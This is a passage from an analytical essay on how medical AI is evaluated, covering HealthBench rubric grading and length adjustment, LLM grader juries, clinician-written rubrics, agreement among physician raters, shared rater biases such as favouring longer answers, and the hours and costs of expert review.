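Macro F1 averages this figure and the same figure for "met". A perfect grader gets 1. The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a score of 0.707 from an independent rerun on 3,000 of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares each physician with the others who graded the same case and reports a single macro F1 for physicians of 0.672, slightly below GPT-4.1's and the 0.698 of another grader, Gemma-4-31B.

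A model can therefore stand in for a second physician on these criteria, in the sense that it disagrees with a physician about as often as another physician would. That is a modest standard, since physicians disagree with each other so often. The check covered only the consensus criteria, while most of a reply's score usually comes from the specific ones. The specific criteria may well be easier to apply, but a good result on the consensus criteria does not guarantee a good result on them. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones. No single correction can therefore convert one grader's scores into the other's, and a score is hard to interpret unless the grader is named.

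### Scores since 2025

When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and its August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored lower than the newest models, but OpenAI cautioned that physicians do not normally write chat replies. A physician who only told the woman in the stroke example to call an ambulance would score 0.56, though many colleagues would consider that advice sufficient.

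Long replies have an advantage because they have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) before and after the adjustment. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of questions from clinicians, with a smaller penalty of 1.47 points.

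| Model | HealthBench: before | After | HealthBench Professional: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On HealthBench, the length adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from ahead of GPT-6 Astra to behind it. The penalty is reasonable, since an unnecessarily long reply is less useful, but OpenAI chose its size, not the physicians who wrote the criteria.

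HealthBench scores are also no longer rising much. OpenAI believes the test is "approaching a noise ceiling", meaning that the remaining differences between leading models may reflect the grading more than the replies. The ceiling can be well below 100 if some criteria are debatable or the grader misapplies them. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in choosing tests for an index of medical AI. It ran eight models of very different strength and dropped any test on which their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. HealthBench failed this requirement, while HealthBench Professional passed.

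OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It has 525 cases, each reviewed by at least three physicians, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports. OpenAI also made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 64.7. These scores show progress on difficult cases, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary ones.

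### Yes-or-no questions and key facts

Rubrics can help human raters as well as automated ones. A Google team tested this in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), on answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The team replaced broad rating-scale questions with narrow yes-or-no questions, and kept only those relevant to the user's query. Raters answered more questions but took about half as long, and they agreed more closely with one another. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

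Narrow questions probably save time because whoever wrote them has largely settled how much each flaw should count, so raters no longer have to decide. This also helps explain the better agreement. But narrow questions do not guarantee agreement. The Belgian clinicians' kappa was low even though most of their questions were yes-or-no.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reduced the rubric to three facts per patient. For each of 30 hospital stays at Stanford, senior physicians read the original discharge summary and chose three facts that no good summary should omit. They could also edit or reject suggestions from a language model. One fact was that the patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed from the cheek. Of the 90 facts, 46 concerned a diagnosis, 36 a change in treatment and only 5 a follow-up.

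A jury of ten language models then checked AI-written summaries of the same stays. Each model decided whether the summary included the fact, and the majority verdict counted. To test the jury, Grolleau and colleagues had seven physicians make the same decisions about 60 summaries and took the physicians' majority as the reference. For comparison, they measured how well each physician agreed with the majority of the other six.

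On summaries that used GPT-4o, the jury's kappa was 0.81 and the average physician's was 0.67. On those that used DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than the average physician's. Grolleau and colleagues concluded that the jury was non-inferior to one physician, meaning that its kappa was at most 0.10 lower. The evidence for this is good for GPT-4o but weaker for DeepSeek-R1, where the 95% interval for the difference extended to −0.11, just past the limit. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 90 facts for each system.

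The jury's task was much narrower than a full review. It checked only for three facts and for statements that contradicted them, so it could miss an invented allergy elsewhere in the summary. Within that scope, it could catch subtle errors. One summary described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when the patient had switched to it from another drug. The jury flagged this, and manual reviewers agreed that the difference mattered for future care.

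GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of the key facts when the model wrote them in one go, and 65% when it worked through the notes in stages. Some of the missing facts may have been impossible for any model to find, because the key facts came from physicians' discharge summaries, which often contain information that isn't in the earlier notes.

### Rubrics for single patient visits

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, applied the idea to a tool that is still changing. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe uses the audio of a visit to update the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 encounters (736 real and 87 synthetic), two per encounter. Canvas Medical paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

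A clinician first read the transcript and the patient's history, then looked at three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the rubric, typically with five weighted criteria. A language model scored each criterion from 0 to 1, and the weighted average gave a score out of 100.

Before accepting a rubric, Shah and colleagues checked that it reproduced the clinician's own choice. The model scored the best and worst notes three times each, and the lowest score for the best note had to exceed the highest score for the worst:

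$$\max_j S(\text{worst}, j) < \min_j S(\text{best}, j), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3$$

The accepted rubrics gave the best note a median lead of 82.9 points, but Shah and colleagues had already thrown out the rubrics that failed to separate these same two notes. The lead shows that the model could apply the clinicians' criteria consistently, but not how well those criteria would pick out the better of two unfamiliar notes.

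Shah and colleagues then used the rubrics to score seven versions of Hyperscribe, with ten notes per encounter from each. The median score was about 84 for the first four versions and 95 for the last three, which came after the company had moved to newer language models. An accepted rubric took a clinician 17.7 minutes on average, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. Two rubrics for an encounter therefore cost $59 and were used to score 70 notes, which is less than a dollar per note, and scoring another version would lower that cost further.

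OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each encounter, for about two cents. Shah and colleagues compared these rubrics with the clinicians' by ranking the ten notes under each rubric. They measured how similar the rankings were using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
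| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions of the notes, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues say this is because most of the later notes were good, which makes any ranking less stable, and because o3's rubrics improved. The second reason is hard to accept because o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, 823 in all, and apparently did not change them between versions of the notes. Agreement between o3's rubrics and clinicians' had already reached 0.44 for the third version. Much of the convergence came from a fall in agreement between clinicians.

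When nearly all the notes were good, o3's rubrics matched the clinicians'. When the notes varied more in quality, which would give a hospital more reason to worry, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better than with o3's. The comparison slightly favoured the clinicians, because o3's rubrics did not have to pass the best-and-worst test. But *RubricBench* (2026), which covers general tasks rather than medicine, also reports that automated judges did worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and that extra computing time did not close the gap.

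### Rubrics or head-to-head comparison?

A more basic objection is that a rubric fixes in advance what a good answer is. In the stroke example, a reply might suggest giving the father a glass of water, which he could choke on. The rubric has no criterion for this, so the reply would lose no points. A reply would also gain no points for useful advice that the physicians had not thought of. A physician who compares two replies directly can take both the dangerous suggestion and the useful advice into account.

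Feng and colleagues used head-to-head comparison in their OpenEvidence study partly because rubrics "presuppose what makes an answer good". They also wrote that rubrics are substantially less accurate than comparisons, especially in fields that need a lot of expertise, citing Yang, Chen and colleagues' (2026) study of legal work, *JudgmentBench*.

In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The model was told to make each answer "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers evaluated the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer with a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they compared the answers in pairs. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order.

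| Measure | Rubric | Head-to-head |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of single comparisons that favoured the intended better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgement. Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task before ranking the three quality levels, and pooling can turn a modest but consistent preference into a perfect ranking. A single head-to-head judgement was right two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Still, the lawyers did better with comparisons and took less time.

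Much of that advantage may come from length. The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their pairs, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the better one. The lawyers chose the better answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, and that without it the lawyers would have been right 57.0% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the figures come from different sets of judgements. The estimate assumes that the new versions differed from the answers they replaced only in length. If they were also better answers, it overstates the effect of length.

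The rubrics' poor result partly supports the objection. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The lawyers' total scores varied widely, so the ties didn't occur because every answer got nearly full marks. The criteria mostly concerned things that did not change with the answers' intended quality. Depth and nuance are hard to put on a checklist, although a better rubric might have captured more of them.

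This is thin evidence for Feng and colleagues' general claim. It comes from one set of legal rubrics, and "accurate" here means recovering an order the researchers created by instructing a model. The differences between neighbouring levels were also faint. GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues used to check them, picked the intended better answer only 67 to 69% of the time. Many medical criteria are more concrete than nuance, and a lawyer's difficulty in scoring a brief is little evidence about whether a grader can see that a reply doesn't mention an ambulance.

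The time saving also matters less than it seems, because the lawyers in the legal study applied the rubrics themselves. In HealthBench a model applies them, so physicians spend no time on a new reply. Experts who compare replies head to head have to start again with every new system. A model can make the comparisons instead, and all eight automated judges that Yang and colleagues tried did better with comparisons than with rubrics. But those comparisons include no expert judgement of the case, while a rubric at least contains what physicians wrote about it.

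Rubrics also show where a model fails. *InclusionMed* reports that ten leading models had a median score on HealthBench Professional of 69.1 for communication with patients and 47.0 for medical calculation. Seven of the ten did worst on criteria about gathering missing information. Physicians comparing replies could explain each preference, but a win rate does not include their reasons. A rubric would also show that two replies had both left out the ambulance, which a preference for one of them would not.

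Experts should probably compare answers directly when choosing between two good ones, and use a rubric when checking many answers for known requirements. The best-and-worst test that Shah and colleagues used combines the two methods, using a clinician's direct choice to check the written criteria. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics during that project, and only 3,060 passed. Some of the failures were probably drafts that the clinician later fixed, and some pairs of notes may have been too similar to separate reliably. Even so, nearly half of the rubrics did not reliably lead the model to the clinician's own choice.

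## How far experts agree, and what that says about the standard

When researchers check a rubric or an automated judge against physicians, the result depends on how consistent the physicians are. In HealthBench, physicians who judged whether the same reply met the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these verdicts to find out why the physicians disagreed.

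The physicians' disagreement rate of 22.5% limits how well any grader can do. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would match only about 89% of the individual verdicts. Much of the physicians' agreement is also due to chance. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on 65% of cases, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.37.

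### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others across the board |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including how a particular physician reacts to a particular reply |

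The first figure means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing harsh graders would not help much. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably.

The criterion clearly affected whether a reply passed, but it explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Rewriting the worst criteria would therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

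Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise by treating the whole remainder, about four-fifths of the variation, as either a physician's particular reaction to a case or plain inconsistency. Their model has no separate term for the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians agreed. The size of each part can be estimated roughly from the disagreement rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement within a case is half that rate, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, noise accounts for about 60% of the variation, and real differences between replies for a little over 20%.

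### Borderline replies and missing information

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good replies and split on middling ones. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases when more than 94% of a reply's verdicts were "met", and on 38.5% when fewer than half were. This pattern is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the same verdicts, and two physicians who disagree always produce a pass rate of 50%. When the two researchers left the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

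Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by whether the uncertainty came from missing information or from unsettled medical knowledge.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because two physicians can easily agree that a good reply should say when the evidence for a treatment is divided. But if a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets and doesn't say what the tablets are, one physician might accept a general answer with a warning, while another might fail any reply that doesn't ask.

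This suggests that benchmark designers could reduce disagreement by putting more information into their cases. The gain would be limited, since the three labels together explain only 3.4% of the variation. Some of the gap may also come from the criteria, because those about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any theme, at 30.0%. A benchmark that supplied every missing detail also couldn't test whether a model asks for missing details.

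### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Physicians disagree about patients as well. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. They also cite field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

The pathologists' 75.3% agreement is a better result than the 77.5% in HealthBench, even though it is slightly lower. Pathologists choose among several diagnoses, so they are less likely to agree by chance than physicians who can only answer "met" or "not met". The pattern of disagreement is similar in both, with the most in the middle of the range.

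Some of that disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a new way to image tissue, cites figures for pathologists who re-read biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. Pathologists who change nearly half of their own atypia diagnoses are unlikely to agree with colleagues more often.

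No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the noise comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20 to 40% of the remainder. Asking some physicians to regrade old cases would measure this and show the most disagreement that better criteria could remove.

### How the question changes agreement

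Experts can agree much more closely than this. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026) had two models recommend treatment for 65 cases of a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Five clinicians from sarcoma teams rated from 1 to 5 how closely each recommendation matched the decision of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists. The clinicians did not know which model had written each recommendation. The ICC for their ratings was 0.929.

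These raters probably agreed so closely because they had an answer key. The board's decisions averaged 79 characters, and the raters were told to ignore wording, so they only had to check whether the treatments matched. The ICC may also overstate their agreement. Raters whose scores differed by more than a point discussed the case until they agreed, which would have raised the ICC if the team calculated it afterwards. And if 0.929 is the ICC for the average of all five raters, the ICC for a single rater is about 0.72, which is still high.

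But the board is not always right, so agreement on whether a recommendation matches its decision does not show whether the recommendation is good. Of the 43 recommendations that differed from the board's decision and could be compared with the German guideline, eight followed the guideline fully.

Agreement can also vary widely within one panel. In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), thirty senior clinicians rated six care plans for one patient with diabetes. Three came from general-purpose models, two from physicians and one from the team's own system. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight criteria. These are the two extremes:

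| Criterion | Average scores of the six plans | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis fits clinical knowledge | 3.70 to 4.33 | 0.045 |
| Western medical treatment is appropriate | 1.37 to 4.07 | 0.771 |

The clinicians' scores for a single plan did not vary much more for diagnosis (standard deviation 0.66 to 1.13) than for treatment (0.51 to 0.94). The main difference was in the plans, which had about equally good diagnoses but treatments that varied more in quality. With only six plans, the estimates are rough, and the true ICC for treatment could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95.

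A low ICC can therefore mean that the outputs were similar. It can also mean that experts hold different standards, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. They had trained together for 90 minutes, but single-rater ICCs on the eight criteria ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do the most harm, and least on those about ADHD.

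Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A second was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2.

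Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, which better measurement cannot resolve. That seems too strong for this criterion. If the rubric had specified whether a reply needs the reminder, the scores would probably have been much closer. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether to require it, but a hospital could settle that once, before rating starts. Narrower criteria may be one reason consistent differences between physicians were so small in HealthBench.

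### What more raters can fix

If raters' errors are independent, averaging several scores cancels part of them. Suppose that real differences between outputs make up a share $r$ of the variance in one rater's scores, and error makes up the other $1-r$. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

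This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For an illustration, take a single-rater value of 0.43, which is the ICC between clinicians that Borgohain and Mariathas cite from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models. Five raters then reach

$$r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.43}{1 + 4 \times 0.43} = \frac{2.15}{2.72} \approx 0.79$$

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
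| Reliability | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The first few raters improve reliability most. Going from one rater to five raises it by 0.36, and adding five more raises it by 0.09. When single raters are very unreliable, the panel has to be large. On the diagnosis criterion in the diabetes study, all thirty clinicians together reached a reliability of only 0.585. By the same formula, it would take 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 when rating whether a reply makes the limits of AI clear.

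Even then, the meaning of the average would be unclear. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither thinks is right. A panel of 42 would give a stable average, but it would mostly measure how many of the psychiatrists want the reminder.

### Errors that raters share

Averaging does nothing about errors that all the raters make. Suppose that rater $j$'s score for output $i$ is the output's true quality $q_i$, plus an error $b_i$ that every rater shares, plus an individual error $e_{ij}$. The average of $k$ raters is

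$$\bar{x}_i = q_i + b_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{ij}$$

As $k$ grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and $b_i$ stays the same. If every physician scores long answers half a point too high, the average of a thousand physicians will also be half a point too high. Agreement statistics can't detect this problem, because the ICC counts any difference the raters agree on as a real difference between outputs, so a shared error can even make a panel look more reliable.

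Physicians seem to favour longer answers, as they did in the OpenEvidence comparison. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons, and the winning answers were again systematically longer.

For 5,168 of those comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues could compare each clinician's preference with that clinician's scores for the two answers. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The preferred answer scored no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, and that collecting more votes would only make a misleading ranking more precise.

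The figures for single votes don't support that strong a claim. The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons and lower on accuracy in 2.1%, so nearly all the rest were ties. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is sensible. Completeness can also affect safety if the missing part is a warning.

It is more worrying that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models did not all answer the same questions, so part of that gap may be due to GPT-OSS-120B getting harder ones.

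Length itself may not be the cause. *MedArena* (2026) also collected clinicians' preferences, and the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After the analysis controlled for other factors, length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text and lists did. A shared preference for neat formatting would cause the same problem, as would a habit of mistaking well-organised answers for accurate ones.

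Adding automated judges to the panel would not necessarily cancel these errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models evaluated answers to the Real-POCQi questions, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. A judge that favors longer answers, as physicians do, will agree with physicians more often without being any better at spotting errors.

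Researchers can correct scores for length, but they have to decide how much of the extra text was useful. In *MeditronFO*, fine-tuned models kept about half of their gain on HealthBench after OpenAI's length adjustment, and two models that had seemed to improve scored lower than they had before fine-tuning.

Omissions are another likely source of shared error, because reviewers easily miss them. If five physicians all fail to notice that an output leaves out a patient's allergy, they will agree perfectly despite the error.

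In the diabetes study, the thirty clinicians agreed closely on a verdict that may be wrong. They gave the plan from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, the lowest average score for Western medical treatment, 1.37 out of 5. Two clinicians later reviewed the three general-purpose models' plans in eight areas of treatment, and judged Doubao's adequate in five and the other two adequate in none. The thirty may have had a good reason for their low score, since the review also found weaknesses in how Doubao's plan treated high blood sugar, which may matter more than the other areas. But Zhang and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons, so nobody can check whether this was one.

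### Judging a model that writes better answers

Physicians may also share gaps in knowledge, which becomes more of a problem as models improve. OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve its models' replies to HealthBench conversations. The Decoder reports that physicians raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models by editing them, while replies they wrote unaided scored lowest. With OpenAI's April 2025 models, the physicians' edits no longer improved the replies.

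Despite this result, the physicians may still have been able to see what was wrong with a reply. GPT-4.1 graded the results against rubrics that mostly give points for what a reply includes, so a physician who cuts a true but unnecessary paragraph may make the reply better for the patient but lower its score. GPT-4.1 was also one of the newer models tested, so it graded its own replies.

Newer comparisons have found similar results. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used about 150 primary care cases. Physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of diagnostic tests and 61.2 for initial treatment, while Claude Opus scored 90.3 and 86.6. About a fifth of the physicians' cases were rated poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Opus.

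In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every criterion and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI ran this test itself and published no figures for how much the physicians on the panel agreed with each other.

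The usual reason for trusting physicians' verdicts on answers better than they would have written themselves is that judging and writing are different skills. A judge can take one claim at a time and look it up, without having to think of everything as a writer does. The OpenAI result is evidence that the model writes better answers than physicians only if physicians can recognise an answer better than the ones they write.

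*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft, or by telling the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group, without knowing how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch.

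The same surgeons could still catch errors in the model's drafts, even though their colleagues, on average, preferred its answers to the surgeons' own. One draft told patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye, and a surgeon corrected it. Another told them to fast for six hours, when two are enough for an operation under local anaesthetic. The colleagues may have preferred the model's answers partly for their length, since the edited answers averaged 335 characters and those written from scratch only 90.

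However, the surgeons directly edited only 34 of 144 drafts, and seeing a draft seems to have lowered their standards. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". A physician rating an answer may be just as willing to accept advice like this, especially when the rest of the answer is good.

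An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the same item as the AI in 21 of 36 notes. The omitted items may have been unimportant, as the study suggests. But physicians who would leave a fact out themselves are unlikely to mark an answer down for omitting it, so skill at judging is probably tied more closely to skill at writing for omissions than for false statements.

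None of this tests the hardest case, in which the model is right and the physician is wrong. In the cataract study, the surgeons knew the correct answer when the model got it wrong. A better test would take questions that physicians had answered incorrectly, as shown by a later biopsy or laboratory result, and ask physicians to choose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. If they did no better than chance, their verdicts would be of little use on questions where a model is more accurate than they are.

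## What expert review costs in hours, people and sample size

A team can estimate the cost of an expert review before recruiting anyone, because the hours are a simple product:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{cases} \times \text{systems} \times \text{raters per output} \times \text{minutes per review}}{60}$$

Suppose a hospital wants to compare four models on 200 cases. It asks six physicians to rate every output, which would raise reliability from 0.43 with one rater to 0.82. At ten minutes each, the 200 × 4 × 6 = 4,800 reviews take 800 hours, or 133 hours per physician, which is more than three full working weeks. This total excludes the time needed to write guidelines, train raters and settle disagreements. The hospital would also have to repeat the reviews for each new set of models.

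The average US physician earned $133.30 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so 800 hours of their time costs $106,640 in wages. The same review by cardiologists, at $218.72 an hour, costs about $175,000. These figures exclude benefits, so an employer would pay more.

Companies that hire physicians to evaluate AI pay similar rates. Mercor recruits experts for AI developers, and its advertisement *Medical Expert* offered US physicians $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 bonus for top performers. This is well above the firm's average rate across all fields, which Fortune (2026) reports as $86.

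Pay is much lower in some countries. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, paid senior doctors in Rwanda about $9.17 for each answer they rated on 11 criteria. At that price, 4,800 reviews would cost about $44,000.

The time per review is harder to estimate than the wage. Clinicians in *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* took an average of 5.1 minutes to review an AI-drafted text for patients with jaw problems. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* puts the time at 15 to 20 minutes for a clinician to search one patient's record for a disease of the esophagus. Those clinicians were not rating model outputs, but a physician who checks a summary for omissions also has to read the record. The table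 applies these times to the hospital's 4,800 reviews.

| Task | Minutes | Hours for 4,800 reviews | Cost at $133.30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers in Real-POCQi | 2.1 | 169 | $22,600 |
| Reviewing an AI draft for patients | 5.1 | 408 | $54,400 |
| The hospital's assumption | 10 | 800 | $106,600 |
| Searching a patient's record | 15 to 20 | 1,200 to 1,600 | $160,000 to $213,300 |

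The cheapest review in the table costs about a tenth as much as the most expensive, but it is also the least thorough.

### What studies do instead

Few studies come near 4,800 reviews. Most of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues examined had at most 100 outputs and 20 raters. The median numbers of outputs and raters for the main uses are even lower. The last column shows the time a study with both median numbers would take if every rater spent ten minutes on every output.

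| Use | Median raters | Median outputs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 2 | 22 | 7 |
| Patient education | 4 | 48 | 32 |
| Answering patients' questions | 3 | 50 | 25 |
| Medical exams and education | 3 | 50 | 25 |

Decision support, where the model suggests diagnoses or treatments, is probably the riskiest of these uses, and it gets about one working day of review. Tam and colleagues suggest that evaluating it requires better-qualified raters, who are harder to find and more expensive.

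Finding willing raters may be a bigger obstacle than paying them, since seven hours of a physician's time cost less than $1,000. Most raters in studies of clinical tasks came from a single institution, which suggests that researchers often asked their colleagues. OpenEvidence offered payment, but only 1.2% of the physicians it invited completed its evaluation.

Studies with more raters tended to evaluate fewer outputs. Tam and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to find many people who can each review a lot of text. A fixed budget would produce the same pattern, since a team that doubles its raters can afford only half as many outputs.

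Some teams use lay raters instead of experts because they cost less and are easier to find. In the largest study in the review, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated 2,995 sentences seven times each. That is nearly 21,000 ratings, but they were about how easy the text was to use. Studies with lay raters generally had more raters and asked them about fewer qualities.

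Using many lay raters instead of a few experts makes sense when the question is whether patients can understand a text. It doesn't help with a wrong dose, which the raters will all miss if none of them knows the right one.

### More outputs or more raters?

A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between rating more outputs and getting more ratings of each one. Suppose it can afford $N$ ratings of a system and wants to know the system's average score. With $k$ raters per output, it can cover $N/k$ outputs. If real differences between outputs have variance $\sigma_o^2$ and each rating adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

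$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{k\,\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N}$$

For a fixed number of ratings, the margin of error is smallest when each output gets one rater ($k = 1$). In the hospital's plan, six raters score each of 200 outputs, giving 1,200 ratings per system. If a single rater's reliability is 0.43, using those ratings on 1,200 different outputs would shrink the margin of error by about 44%, because each new output adds information about the system, while another rating of the same output only reduces the noise in its score.

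Evaluations outside medicine support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar choice in a test of AI search systems, which could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. To cover more topics within the budget, human judges checked whether the first passage supported the sentence and left the rest unchecked.

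The formula assumes that errors are independent, an assumption that fails if one strict physician rates everything. The hospital should still divide the outputs among several physicians, giving some outputs to more than one physician to measure agreement.

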